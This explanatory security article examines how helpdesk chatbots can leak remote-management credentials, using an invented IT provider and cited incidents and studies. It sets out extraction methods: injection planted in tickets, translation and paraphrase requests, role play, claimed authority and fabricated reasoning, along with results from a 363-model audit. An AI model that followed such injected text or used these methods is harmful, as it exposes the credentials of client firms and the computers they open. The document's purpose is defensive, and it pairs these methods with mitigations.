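# Prompt injection against helpdesk chatbots that can leak remote-management credentials

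## What a helpdesk chatbot is and what remote-management credentials open

A helpdesk chatbot is a language model that answers support questions from customers or employees, often with access to company documents and systems. Companies use these chatbots for routine IT problems such as forgotten passwords, printers that drop off the network and updates that break something. Technicians often handle the same kinds of problems by connecting to the user's computer with a remote-management credential, which is a password, key, token or code that lets its holder see, control or run commands on another computer or device remotely. Some helpdesk chatbots can access these credentials, and an outsider who gets one from the chatbot can do what the technician could do. One way to get one is prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its developer's.

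### How the chatbot works

A helpdesk chatbot is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and generates a likely continuation piece by piece. The model itself keeps no record of earlier exchanges, so each time a reply is due, ordinary software gives it all the relevant text. This text, called the context, normally starts with the system prompt, which a developer writes before any conversation to set the model's role and rules. The user's messages and the model's earlier replies follow.

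A language model on its own can chat, but it has no information about a particular company's printers. Developers therefore add retrieval, in which software searches a knowledge base (help articles, manuals, technicians' notes) for passages that resemble the question and copies the best matches into the model's context. They also add tools, which are functions the model can call, such as a ticket search, a password reset or a remote command. To call one, the model writes a short piece of text in an agreed format that names the function and the values to use. The surrounding software then runs the function and adds the result to the context. The software has its own login to the ticket system or the technicians' console, which provides whatever authority the action needs.

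Tarnbrook is an invented IT provider that looks after 3,000 computers at 40 client firms. Its technicians use remote monitoring and management (RMM) software, which lets IT staff manage many computers from one console. Its chatbot answers employees of all 40 firms and has a system prompt, a knowledge base, a ticket search and an RMM tool that can look up a computer and run a script on it. The RMM tool signs in to the console with the key to a service account, which is an account for a program rather than a person. Because questions can come from any client, Tarnbrook gave the service account rights over every client's computers. Tarnbrook has not yet installed an output filter, which is ordinary code that checks the model's reply before the user sees it. It also has no vault, which is a separate system that stores credentials and applies them to approved requests without showing them to the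 model.

Suppose an employee at one client, a dental practice, writes that the appointment program has not opened since the morning. The software sends the model the system prompt, the message and a knowledge-base article about that program. The model calls the ticket search and finds two tickets from other practices with the same complaint. It then calls the RMM tool, finds that last night's update reached the employee's computer, and replies with the workaround from the article.

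By that point the context contains text written by at least five people: the developer, the employee, the technician who wrote the article, and two strangers who filed tickets. The model receives it all as a single stream. The software labels each part by origin (system, user, tool and so on), but *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) describes these labels as conventions that aren't backed by any separation in the model's architecture. The model has to infer which parts carry authority. Developers train models to prioritize the system prompt over the user, and the user over retrieved text. This training helps but can fail.

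### Prompt injection and its neighbours

Zoppi Serpa and colleagues describe prompt injection in terms of two tasks. The model has an original task, normally the one in its system prompt, and somebody's text contains a different one. The injection succeeds if the model carries out the different task instead of the original. Neither task has to be malicious. In their example, a model that should summarise a book writes a cheesecake recipe.

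Direct injection is prompt injection that the attacker types or speaks in the conversation. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues list a well-known case from 2023, in which a customer got a Chevrolet dealer's sales bot to accept one dollar for a new Tahoe. Indirect injection is placed in something the model reads later, such as a ticket, an email or a web page, so the attacker may never speak to the chatbot. They also list a 2024 case in which a message that researchers planted in a public Slack channel made Slack's AI assistant leak data from private channels. At Tarnbrook, the two tickets in the dental example are an opening for indirect injection, because anyone who can file a ticket can put text in front of the model while it serves someone else. The two forms differ only in channel, so an attacker who disguises a request as a story or a translation but sends it in the chat is still using direct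 injection.

Jailbreaking is related to prompt injection, and the two often go by the same name. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues treat jailbreaking as the subset of injection that aims at harmful output, such as hate speech or instructions for violence. Jailbreaks try to get around the safety policy that the maker trained into the model. Leaking a password doesn't break that policy, because a password is an ordinary string of characters that only the deploying company's rules make secret. So a buyer who hears that a model resists jailbreaks has learned little about whether it will leak Tarnbrook's credentials.

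Ordinary software flaws differ from both. A programmer leaves out a check, an attacker finds the gap, and the vendor ships a new version with the check added. This fully repairs that flaw, and anyone can verify the repair. Prompt injection usually involves no missing line of code to add, because the model is processing text as it always does.

An attacker sometimes doesn't need injection. If Tarnbrook's RMM tool acts on whatever computer name it receives, and no code checks whether the person asking has any right to that computer, an attacker can simply ask the chatbot to act on someone else's computer. Security engineers call this a confused deputy, a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Adding the missing check in ordinary code fixes the problem, but a better-behaved model does not, so it matters which fault a company has.

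### The kinds of remote-management credential

Remote-management credentials differ in how many computers they open and how long they remain valid. The table lists them roughly from narrowest to widest access. Details vary by product, and an administrator can tighten the limits on almost all of them.

| Credential | What its holder can do | How long it works |
|---|---|---|
| One-time session code | See or control one computer while its user is present and agrees | Usually minutes as a code; the session runs until someone ends it |
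| Unattended-access password | Take over one computer with nobody sitting at it | Until someone changes it |
| Local administrator password | Change anything on one computer, and on any other that shares the password; from afar only where the network admits remote logins | Until a person or a rotation tool changes it |
| SSH key (for command-line logins to servers and network devices) | Run commands on every machine that trusts the key, with the rights of the account it opens | Often indefinitely, until an administrator removes it from each machine |
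| VPN key | Join the company's internal network from outside; further credentials are normally necessary to control a computer there | Until it expires or an administrator revokes it |
| RMM console login | Whatever the technician's account permits, on every computer that account covers | Until someone disables the account or changes the password; a second login factor may stop a thief who has only the password |
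| RMM API key (a key for programs) | Much of what the console allows, by program and often at many computers at once | Until its expiry date, if it has one |

The one-time code is probably the least harmful of these for a chatbot to leak, but a single use can give an intruder lasting access. Microsoft (2026) described intruders who contacted employees through Teams, posed as IT staff and persuaded them to open Quick Assist, the remote-help program in Windows, and read back its connection code. Once they controlled the screen, the intruders installed software that restarted at every sign-in and took commands over the internet. They then tried to reach other machines on the network, including domain controllers, the servers that hold a company's user accounts. Microsoft recommends that employees verify any unsolicited offer of support through a known internal channel and that administrators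 limit which remote-support programs can run. The campaign did not involve a chatbot, but the same measures would apply if one had been involved.

API keys deserve more worry than they usually get, because they bypass the login screen, where a company has put its defences. In November 2026 attackers sent commands through ScreenConnect, a remote-support product, to at least 288 computers in 48 organisations, about a third of them within ten minutes. According to *SCKit ScreenConnect attacks*, in which the competing vendor Splashtop relays findings by the security firm Huntress, the attackers got in through a third-party extension. Two versions of it accepted a blank access key if an administrator had never set one, and the requests bypassed ScreenConnect's user accounts, roles and second login factor. Most of the installations Huntress found were legitimate ones that someone had added for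 a project and left in place.

That was again a software fault, and the remedy was to disable the extension. But two years after launch, a chatbot's RMM tool can also fairly be called a forgotten integration with a standing key. Splashtop advises companies to keep an inventory of integrations, limit each key to the actions its integration needs, give keys an expiry date and log what integrations do. All of this advice also applies to Tarnbrook's service account.

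### What intruders did with a technician session

The exploitation of SimpleHelp in 2026 shows most clearly what an attacker can do with the widest of these credentials. SimpleHelp is remote-support and RMM software, popular with IT helpdesks and with managed service providers, firms that run other companies' IT as Tarnbrook does. Technicians can log in through OpenID Connect, a standard in which a separate identity service issues a cryptographically signed token identifying the person. The receiving program should check the signature before accepting the token. SimpleHelp did not, so anyone who could reach a vulnerable server could write a token with any identity they chose and obtain a technician session.

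According to Bramble's *CVE-2026-48558*, published on the vendor's site, the security firm Horizon3.ai found the flaw on 21 May 2026 and reported it the next day, SimpleHelp released corrected versions on 26 May, and Horizon3.ai disclosed the flaw publicly on 12 June. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added it to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities on 29 June. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *SimpleHelp security advisory (AV26-642)* (2026) confirms this date. CISA's entry, reproduced in CIRCL's public vulnerability database as *CVE-2026-48558 (GCVE-0-2026-48558)* (2026), set 2 July as the deadline for mitigation and marked use in ransomware campaigns as "Unknown".

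According to SimpleHelp's notice, a server was vulnerable only if an administrator had configured OpenID Connect, connected a group of technicians to it and allowed "group authenticated logins" for that group, a setting that is off by default in new groups. Help Net Security's *SimpleHelp RMM flaw could give attackers full access to managed endpoints (CVE-2026-48558)* reported that about 7.2% of servers in a random sample used the vulnerable login method, and the other conditions would reduce that share further. Where all the conditions held, the second login factor did not stop the intruder, who could register their own device for the new account, as Bramble explains.

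The session's access then depended on the technician group's permissions. SimpleHelp warns that even without administrative rights over the server, an intruder might steal data from the connected machines or install malware on them. Blackpoint Cyber's *A Djinn in the Machine* describes an intrusion in which this happened. The intruder used SimpleHelp's file transfer and remote commands to install a malicious program, which Blackpoint named TaskWeaver, on the managed computers in bulk. TaskWeaver's only function was to download and run more code, in this case a credential-stealing program that searched Windows, macOS and Linux machines for SSH keys, cloud logins, access to source code, saved browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. The program also took the tokens that AI coding assistants use to connect to databases and cloud accounts, which give a thief the same access the assistant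 had.

RMM access attracts attackers because malicious commands sent through the management software look like support work, and one server gives access to all the customers behind it. Blackpoint notes that the stolen SSH and cloud keys still work after the infected computers are taken off the network, so it advises providers to do more than install the patch. They should keep the console off the open internet, restrict each technician to particular customers and treat every credential that was accessible from an affected machine as exposed. If a server cannot be updated immediately, Bramble suggests limiting technician logins to approved network addresses.

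At the start of August, N-able also disclosed active attacks on N-central, an RMM platform like SimpleHelp. The attackers used a flaw that gave "administrative control" of the server without a login, according to Rapid7's *CVE-2026-18577* (2026). By 19 August, ASD's ACSC (2026), the Australian government's cyber security centre, had seen attackers target N-central in Australia too. According to Sophos' *N-able N-central exploitation results in RMM tool deployment*, the intruders installed additional RMM tools and network tunnels, which kept a way in for them.

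The SimpleHelp flaw was a missing signature check, which version 5.5.16 fixed, and the attack did not involve a language model. The case is relevant to helpdesk chatbots because of the access that the login gave. If Tarnbrook's chatbot leaked a technician's credential, an attacker could use it to open the same kind of session on a fully patched RMM server, and the server's log would show a valid login.

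### What is on public record

There is no confirmed public case of criminals tricking a helpdesk chatbot into revealing remote-management credentials. Three searches on 4 December 2026, one of the web and two of the news, found none. This is only modest evidence that it has not happened. A company that lost credentials this way would have little reason to disclose it, and might not know, since few intrusion reports trace events as far back as a support chat. Criminals may also have seldom tried, because forged logins and phone calls from fake IT staff have worked so well for them.

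The closest criminal case involves Instagram. Over the weekend of 31 May to 1 June 2026, attackers had Meta's AI support assistant attach a new email address to other people's accounts and then triggered a password reset, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Helpdesk Hijack* (2026). The assistant accepted the address without valid proof of ownership. The attackers took over a former Obama White House account, among others. SC Media's *Meta AI customer support tricked into forwarding password reset codes* puts the combined value of the short, sought-after account names at over $1 million, and reports that Meta has fixed the fault and denies any breach of its systems. The chatbot did give attackers a credential, but it opened social media accounts rather than computers. The weakness also looks more like a confused deputy than a clever injection, because the reset tool ran before anything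 had established who was asking. An identity check in ordinary code before the tool runs would prevent this.

In a related case in August 2025, researchers at Cybernews got the support chatbot of the computer maker Lenovo to expose the session cookies of human support agents, as Fisher (2025) reported in *Lenovo's Customer Service AI Chatbot Got Tricked Into Revealing Sensitive Information*. A session cookie is the token that keeps a browser logged in, so a thief could have entered the support system without a password. This case is closer to a helpdesk's own systems than the Meta case, though a support agent's chat console is still quite different from an RMM console. Tying each session to the agent's own device would make a stolen cookie useless.

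During an audit commissioned by a large professional services firm, cybersecurity professor Ali Dehghantanha obtained confidential client and project information just by talking to the firm's AI assistant, according to the University of Guelph's *AI Chatbots Are Giving Away Your Company's Data* (2025). He blamed the chatbot's access to far more data than it needed and the lack of any system to detect manipulation. Inti De Ceukelaire, who earned over $50,000 in bug bounties by testing customer-service chatbots, found some that would send a phishing email from the company's own address, according to Heaton's *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?* (2026).

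*AI Chatbots Used as Backdoors in New Cyberattacks* (Underhill, 2025) describes a malware campaign that did not happen, though it would have been the closest precedent. The October 2025 article said the campaign was "first detected in mid-September 2025" and that attackers planted instructions in customer reviews, extracted API credentials from a chatbot's system prompt and then ran commands on the company's servers. No victim has come forward, and the account matches a scenario that Trend Micro, a security company, wrote about a customer-service bot called FinBot to show how such an attack could unfold.

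## How the credentials come within the chatbot's reach

A helpdesk chatbot can leak a credential only if somebody has put that credential within reach of the model or the software around it. Some people write the credential into text that the software later copies into the model's context, and the chatbot can then repeat it in a reply. Others connect a tool to a system with a login that the tool uses no matter who is chatting. That login stays inside the software, but an attacker may still get the chatbot to use it. Most of these people were trying to finish a job, and at the time only the IT department could see what they wrote.

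### The system prompt

Developers who put a key in the system prompt are usually trying to get a first version working. Suppose Tarnbrook's chatbot began with only a general tool for sending web requests, and the developer pasted the RMM API key into the system prompt so that the model could attach it to each request. This was quicker than storing the key safely and writing code to fetch it. But the software sends the system prompt to the model in every conversation, so the key is in the context whenever an employee of any of the 40 clients uses the chatbot. The developer will probably add a rule against revealing the key, but users can often persuade a model to break such rules.

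Outsiders can't count the keys in private system prompts, but they can count those in a similar kind of text, the instruction files that tell a coding agent how to work on a project. Many developers publish these files along with their code. Radware's *The New .env* examined the credentials in them. In two-thirds of the projects that leaked a credential this way, the key appeared in none of the other documentation, so the developers had been careful elsewhere. Radware explains that an AI tool reads the file word for word, so a placeholder would not work, and developers put in the live key and leave it there. The same is true of a key in a system prompt.

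Microsoft (2026) lists hard-coded credentials among the ten configuration mistakes it keeps seeing in agents built with Copilot Studio, its tool for making chatbots with little programming. It supplies a search query that administrators can use to find these credentials. An administrator who finds one should cancel it as well as delete it from the agent, because earlier users of the chatbot may already have a copy.

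The best-known report of criminals taking credentials from a system prompt is Underhill's account of a supposed malware campaign. The story came from *How Your AI Chatbot Can Become a Backdoor*, which Trend Micro had published a day earlier, on 8 October 2025. Trend Micro introduces it there as "a phased attack scenario targeting a fictitious mid-sized company". The article's opening may have misled Underhill, because Trend Micro claims there that adversaries are "actively exploiting" AI applications.

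The two accounts also differ on where the credentials were. In Trend Micro's scenario, a planted review makes the chatbot reveal its system prompt, which names internal tools but contains no keys. One of those tools has far more access than a customer-service bot needs, and the program behind it has an ordinary flaw that lets an attacker run commands on the server. The attackers find the API keys in a configuration file on that server. In Underhill's account, the API credentials were in the system prompt itself. Keeping keys out of the prompt would have prevented the attack Underhill describes, but preventing Trend Micro's would have required a narrower tool and a program that never runs the model's text as a command.

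### Knowledge-base articles and old tickets

Technicians write passwords into tickets so that the next shift can finish a job without phoning them. They also write them into how-to articles, such as one on reconnecting a dental practice's X-ray computer after a power cut. This is untidy but fairly low-risk while only technicians read the archive. Then the company adds a chatbot and lets it retrieve from the whole archive, because more material gives better answers. At Tarnbrook, this expands the readership from a roomful of technicians to every employee of 40 firms, though nobody has decided to show them any passwords.

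A chatbot can reveal a password without an attack. Retrieval picks passages that resemble the question, so a receptionist who asks in good faith about the X-ray computer may receive an article that still contains the password.

Ticket archives are private, so it's hard to know how often technicians paste credentials into them. Public code gives some idea. Docker reports that GitGuardian, a company that scans for exposed credentials, found roughly 28.65 million new hard-coded secrets on public GitHub in 2025. That is a vendor's own count, and some of those secrets will have been fake or no longer valid. Still, if programmers expose this many in public, technicians have probably pasted plenty into ticketing systems they thought of as private.

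The obvious remedy is to scan the archive before the chatbot gets access and change every password that turns up, but a scan can miss passwords. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* reports on a study of secrets in AI coding agents' files by Apiiro, an application-security company. Two popular scanners mostly missed passwords typed into commands, because scanners look for the format of a key, such as a maker's prefix or a long random string, and these passwords look like ordinary words. A password that a technician mentions halfway through a sentence is even harder to detect. A clean scan is therefore decent evidence that the archive holds no API keys, but weak evidence that it holds no passwords. Tarnbrook would be safer if it searched only articles that somebody had written or checked for customers, and not raw tickets.

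### What the tools return

Whatever a tool returns normally enters the model's context, and developers often return the whole record because that is less work than choosing fields and a later question might need another field. In the dental example from Tarnbrook, the lookup was meant to check whether last night's update had reached the employee's computer. The RMM record for that computer may also include its unattended-access password and a technician's free-text note containing the local administrator login. Anyone whose question prompts the lookup can then try to get those details out of the chatbot. A few lines of code that pass on only the computer's name, status and last update would remove the problem for this tool.

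Printed output is an easier route to overlook. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, studied skills, which are packages that combine written instructions for a model with scripts it can run. They randomly sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 skills on SkillsMP, a public marketplace, in February 2026. A keyword search and an automated analysis of text and code narrowed the sample to 3,156 candidates. The researchers ran each candidate in an isolated environment with mock credentials, each marked so that they could trace where it went. They ran it three times normally and three times with instructions planted in the material it was reading. In these tests, 1,427 skills did something suspicious. Three of the researchers reviewed all of them by hand and cleared 907.

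That left 520 skills, 3.1% of the sample, with 1,708 security issues between them. Chen and colleagues judged 83 of the skills malicious and attributed the issues in the other 437 to negligence. The negligent skills had 1,371 issues, and in 1,007 of these a script exposed a credential in its output, mostly through leftover debugging lines. For example, a developer prints a token to check that a login works and forgets to delete the line. In an ordinary program the token appears on the developer's own screen, but agent software captures the printed output and puts it into the model's context, where a user can ask for it.

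Most helpdesk tools are not marketplace skills, so the 3.1% figure is weak evidence of how many of them leak. The same mechanism applies to helpdesks, though, and is worse there because the person using the chatbot may be a stranger, while the person using a skill often owns the credential it prints. Chen and colleagues also report that 466 of the 520 skills leaked credentials during normal execution. That seems inconsistent with their own classification, in which 237 of the skills behaved normally in ordinary runs and exposed credentials when they processed planted instructions. The count of printed credentials seems more reliable.

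Chen and colleagues recommend that agent software remove recognisable credentials from printed output before the model reads it. After the original owners deleted keys that developers had written directly into a skill's code, the same keys remained in more than 50 independent copies of the projects.

A tool can also return too much because the model requested more data than it needed. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports a case from NordLayer, a network-security company. During a routine code review, an AI coding assistant could not find its configuration file, so it read all of the computer's environment variables, which are named settings that the operating system passes to programs and often include passwords. Over ten sessions, the assistant repeatedly read entire configuration files, exposing production passwords and HR tokens. This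 kept happening because the warnings it received did not carry over between sessions.

The case became news partly because the assistant "confessed", but a model's account of its own conduct is generated text, so session logs would be much better evidence. The underlying fault is common. A task needs one setting from a file that holds many secrets, but the tool can only read the whole file. A helpdesk chatbot with a general file-reading tool would have the same weakness. A tool that returns only the named setting would avoid it.

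### The tool's own login

Every tool that connects to another system needs a login there, and the tool's developer chooses which one. Tarnbrook's developer chose the service account that covers every client. Developers at other companies often use their own account, which they already have and know will work.

Copilot Studio makes this choice explicit. A tool can run with "end-user credentials", where the person chatting signs in, or with "maker-provided credentials", where everyone uses the access of the person who built the agent. BeyondTrust's *Inside Copilot Studio* gives the example of a chatbot in a company's Slack that answers questions about Jira, a system for tracking work. If the chatbot runs on its maker's credentials, guest subcontractors who can open only a few Slack channels can ask it about every ticket the maker can see.

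Whether maker credentials are the default is less clear than security writers suggest. BeyondTrust, which sells products for controlling privileged access, wrote that Copilot Studio "often selects" maker credentials when someone sets up a tool. Simon Maxwell-Stewart, one of its researchers, went further in TechNadu's *How Microsoft Copilot Studio Creator Permissions Expand the Blast Radius* and called them the default. Some builders have found the opposite. Duffy (2026), writing on Microsoft's question forum, wanted colleagues to get data from ServiceNow, a ticket system that many helpdesks use, through his own read-only access, and had to find the setting and switch it to maker-provided credentials himself. In a similar case on the blog It Ain't Boring, a tool kept failing on end-user credentials and "just worked" after the switch.

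Microsoft states in its documentation that both options are available to makers by default, but not which one a new tool starts with. The starting option may depend on the kind of tool, or Microsoft may have changed it. So the claim that tools run on their creator's credentials by default does not hold for every tool, though makers can still choose those credentials unless an administrator prevents it. Administrators have had a new control for this since 25 August 2026, according to a Microsoft notice reposted by the IT firm itelio, but it is off until someone turns it on. Microsoft also announced a check that stops people sharing agents that rely on a maker's credentials. The preview date was 24 July, according to another notice itelio reposted, and Microsoft planned the general release for September in its roadmap entry, *Microsoft Copilot Studio* (2026).

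Blocking maker credentials breaks some agents, which may explain why Microsoft leaves the control off. According to Microsoft's documentation, the block immediately switches every tool of every agent in the affected environment to the end user's login. Agents that run on a schedule or in the background fail because nobody is there to sign in. The block also covers stored API keys. Companies should therefore try it in a test environment and warn users before applying it to a working helpdesk.

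End-user credentials are clearly the better choice for mail, files or tickets, where employees have their own accounts. They don't solve Tarnbrook's problem, though, because a dental receptionist has no account on the RMM console and shouldn't get one. The RMM tool will have to keep its own login, and the tool's safety will depend on how limited that login's permissions are and on whether ordinary code checks which computer the receptionist may ask about.

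The risk also remains after the people who created it leave. Microsoft's list of common mistakes includes agents with no active owner, and no one is responsible for noticing that such an agent's tools still have rights it no longer needs.

### Logs, error messages and memory

Software often makes further copies of a credential without anyone choosing to. For example, a developer may turn on detailed logging to find a fault, and the log then records each request in full, including the key that authorised it. Many chatbots also save a summary of each conversation so that returning users don't have to repeat themselves. If an employee typed a password into the chat, the summary may include it. People who run the logging system can read any credential in the logs. Later users of the chatbot can also read these credentials if it has a tool that searches the logs or a memory that several people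 share.

Apiiro's findings on coding agents show how quickly such copies build up. When a developer tells Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to stop asking permission for a command, it saves the exact command, including any password, in a settings file. Claude Code tries to keep the file out of published code, but that protection has gaps. Apiiro found 104,185 public copies of these files on GitHub, with 2,539 secrets in them. The secrets included dozens of SSH logins for the root account, which give remote users full control of a server. Apiiro also found secrets in chat transcripts, agents' memory files and handoff notes. Anthropic has said it is looking into how to prevent this.

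An error message can be worse than a log, because it may go straight to an outsider. *We don't need to hack your AI Agent*, by Rehme, Piontek and Marx of Security Research Labs (SRLabs), describes a review of a large organisation's AI assistant, which anyone could reach over the internet. The web page loaded code that contained the address of the server behind the assistant, which is common and often harmless. But the server ran on Django, a framework for building web applications, and someone had left its debug mode on. In that mode, an error produces a page showing the program's internal details, including its environment variables. Anyone could bring up this page by sending a faulty request, without logging in.

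The page contained the system prompt and the username and password of the application's administrator. The researchers used this login to enter the administration panel, which had no second login factor and no limit on who could reach it. They could read every conversation, open users' files and change how the assistant behaved. The panel also displayed live access tokens for the assistant's users, issued by Microsoft Entra ID, the organisation's login service. The researchers confirmed with a sample request that one token let them look up any user's profile in a directory of millions of employee accounts. They reported the problem and the organisation fixed it.

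Rehme and colleagues did not use prompt injection or involve the model, so a company could have trained its chatbot never to reveal a secret and still lost the same data. The token they tested could read staff profiles but, as far as they report, could not control computers. The same mistake would be more serious at Tarnbrook, because the key to the RMM service account might well be among the environment variables. The standard fixes are to turn off debug mode on public servers, put the administration panel behind a second factor and a restricted network, and avoid storing other people's tokens in readable form.

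These stores still exist when the chatbot runs on someone else's platform. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) recalls that in 2024 the AI platform Hugging Face disclosed unauthorised access to secrets that customers had stored for their hosted applications, and advised the affected customers to replace them. The paper points out that this does not show that anyone took or used every secret. The incident is still a good reason for a company to know in advance which keys it has given to a platform and how to replace them quickly.

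### One password through five stages

Kenney and colleagues describe credential exposure as a chain of five stages: introduction, propagation, trigger, execution and persistence. They work for Corvic AI, which sells a vault that they test in the same paper, so they have an interest in where the chain seems easiest to break. The stages are a way of organising the problem and do not depend on the vault.

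Introduction happens when a reusable secret enters text or configuration that the system handles. For example, in March a Tarnbrook technician repairs a reception computer at a dental practice and types its local administrator password into the ticket for the evening shift.

During propagation, the software makes more copies of the password. When another practice reports a similar fault, the ticket search returns the whole ticket, which puts the password in the model's context. The log records the tool result, and the conversation memory keeps a summary that includes the password. A nightly job turns solved tickets into draft knowledge-base articles, and the search index stores a copy of the new article. By summer the password is in the ticket, the log, the memory, the article and the index, but the technician knows only about the copy in the ticket.

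The chatbot may then reveal one of the copies because of prompt injection, either typed into the chat or planted in a ticket. Kenney and colleagues also count ordinary model error as a trigger, so an honest employee with a similar question could cause the leak. In August, someone who is not an employee asks the right question and receives the password.

Execution means using the access the credential gives. The practice's network accepts remote logins, and Tarnbrook set up all twelve of the practice's computers with the same administrator password. The intruder signs in to the reception computer and then to the other eleven. Persistence means that the credential still works without the chatbot. The intruder can sign in again in September from their own computer, even if Tarnbrook has switched the chatbot off by then.

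Kenney and colleagues argue that good design can eliminate the introduction and propagation stages. If no reusable credential enters anything the model or its tools can read, most of the copies are never made. Such design does not prevent execution and persistence, because a chatbot that holds no secret can still run a destructive command that its tools allow. Researchers have studied the trigger stage most, and it remains hard to prevent. Kenney and colleagues cite a test by Liu and colleagues, who found that none of ten defences against prompt injection was robust.

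Keeping passwords out of tickets and limiting what a leaked one can open is probably more effective for Tarnbrook than trying to make the model refuse every clever question. The technician could use a password manager for handovers. A separate password for each computer would have limited the intruder to the reception desk, and a tool that changes each password after use would have made the one in the ticket useless by the next morning. If the August leak has already happened, Tarnbrook should change the password on all twelve computers before looking for copies. Deleting the ticket would leave four other copies, and the intruder's own copy would still work.

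## How a conversation draws out a secret the model has been told to keep

Suppose the RMM API key is still in Tarnbrook's system prompt, where the developer first pasted it, and its only protection is an instruction in the same prompt never to reveal it. An attacker reaches the chatbot through a dental practice's support page. They have no login to the RMM console, can't see the system prompt and have no special software, so they can only use the chat window.

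### Why the order does not bind

An ordinary program keeps a key safe because none of its code sends the key to the screen. A language model has no such safeguard because it generates every reply from its whole context, where the key and the order to protect it are both text. The order makes a reply containing the key less likely but cannot rule one out.

Training teaches models to rank the system prompt above the user and the user above retrieved text, an ordering called the instruction hierarchy. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues credit Wallace and colleagues (2024) with formalising it. Wallace and colleagues found that models often gave the developer's text the same priority as text from untrusted strangers, and that training on conversations where the two conflict made models more robust. But a model learns this ranking from examples, so it can fail on a conflict unlike any of them.

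Models can reveal secrets in conversation partly because they don't reliably track who is speaking. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five role labels, such as system, user and tool, and trained a simple classifier to recognise the label from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the differences that the labels caused.

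The researchers applied the classifier to a short conversation about gardening that included the model's own reasoning. The classifier gave that passage an 85% probability of being reasoning with the correct labels, 83% with no labels, and 85% when they labelled the entire conversation as the user's text. In that last case, the probability that the passage came from the user was only 2%. The model was relying on how the text sounded, and the labels made almost no difference.

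Ye and colleagues then turned this into an attack. They added fabricated reasoning, written in the style of the model's own, to 313 harmful requests. Six OpenAI models that had complied with at most 4% of such requests then complied with about 60% on average. Absurd justifications worked nearly as well as plausible ones. Rewording the fabricated reasoning to remove its style, while keeping the argument, cut the success rate from 61% to 10%. These requests tested the makers' safety training, so the 60% is a poor guide to how often a model would leak Tarnbrook's key. The finding about labels probably applies to the key too, because a secrecy order also depends on the model telling the developer's text from a stranger's.

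When a model writes each new piece of text, it assigns attention weights to all the earlier pieces, which determine how much each one influences the result. In *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured how much attention went to the secrecy order and how much to the attacker's request. In successful attacks, the request already dominated at the first word of the reply, while in failed attacks the split was more even. They call this shift toward the request "attention drift".

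This seems to happen because the model is composing an answer to the request, so the request's words get slightly higher relevance scores than the order's words. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights, each proportional to e raised to the score. Text that scores one point higher gets 2.7 times the weight, and text that scores three points higher gets 20 times, so slightly more relevant text can have much more influence. Yang and colleagues observed attention drifting from the order to the request in three small open models with seven or eight billion parameters, so larger commercial models may behave differently. They also designed a defence that pushes attention back towards the order. It reduced leaks, which is some evidence that the drift is a cause of them.

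### The course of an attack

An attacker at Tarnbrook would probably begin by posing as an employee with a slow computer. They might ask what the chatbot can help with and whether it can check for a missing update. From the answers, they would learn that the chatbot can look up computers in an RMM console, so a key for that console must exist somewhere. Tarnbrook can't prevent this, because a helpdesk has to tell people what it does, so it should assume that outsiders know which tools the chatbot has.

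Next the attacker might ask for the key outright. The chatbot's refusal confirms that there is something to protect, and a few variations on the request show which words trigger a refusal. For instance, the chatbot may refuse to discuss the key but describe the rest of its instructions. Ye and colleagues argue that in most current defences the model recognises a familiar kind of attack rather than working out whether the speaker has the authority to ask. An attacker who knows which wording the model recognises can avoid it. A run of refusals in one account's log also gives Tarnbrook an early warning that takes little effort to collect.

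The attacker then stops asking for the key and gives the model a task on text that contains it. They might ask for routine work on the model's instructions. Models get a lot of training on this kind of work, and nothing in the request looks like theft.

Finally, the attacker tries to log in with the key to check that it is real, since models sometimes invent plausible ones. A failed login with a well-formed key that Tarnbrook never issued would therefore be worth investigating.

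### NEVAN: one secret and 363 models

The broadest test of whether models obey a secrecy order is NEVAN, the audit that Zoppi Serpa and colleagues published in November 2026. They took the catalogue of OpenRouter, a service that offers models from many companies through one connection, removed duplicates and batch versions, and froze the list at 363 models on 6 October. Each model received the same short system prompt, which contained a random 16-character code and an order never to reveal it. The order listed disguises that the model should also refuse, including poetry, riddles, games and translation.

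A researcher steered the attacker, an AI coding agent called OpenCode running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The agent could reach the target models only through a local program that recorded every exchange and reported whether an attempt had succeeded. The program blanked out the code in whatever the agent read, so the agent could not carry it from one conversation to the next. Once a model revealed the code, the researchers counted that model as captured and tried later techniques only on the remaining models.

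The agent captured 296 of the 363 models, or 82%. Fifty gave ordinary replies but never revealed the code, and the other 17 couldn't be tested because, for example, they produced only audio or were no longer available. Of the 296 captures, 234 came from techniques written into the plan beforehand. The agent then worked alone for about five and a half hours and added 59. Techniques from the research literature added two, and one more came after the researcher took over again. The agent also captured four models released after the freeze, for a total of 300.

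The table groups the 300 captures by what the attacker asked for.

| Family | What the attacker asks for | Models captured this way first |
|---|---|---|
| Language work | A translation, paraphrase or localised version of the instructions, with any codes left unchanged | 237 |
| Clerical and coding chores | The instructions as a completed form, a renumbered text or a saved file | 30 |
| A supposedly private space | Reasoning about the secret in a part of the reply that the user allegedly cannot see | 19 |
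| Role play | An exercise in which the model plays both attacker and target | 8 |
| Claimed authority and small commitments | Disclosure for an audit, or as the last item in a series of harmless questions | 6 |

These counts depend on the order of the attempts. Translation into French came first and got 116 models to reveal the secret. Claimed authority may look weak partly because it was mostly tried on models that had already resisted another technique.

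Of the 300 captures, 170 used a language other than English, and 119 of those were in French. NEVAN can't show whether models guard secrets less carefully in other languages, and 67 models that had resisted the French request revealed the code when the agent asked for a paraphrase in plain English. These requests all treat the system prompt as a document to work on. 116 models translated the order even though it banned translation.

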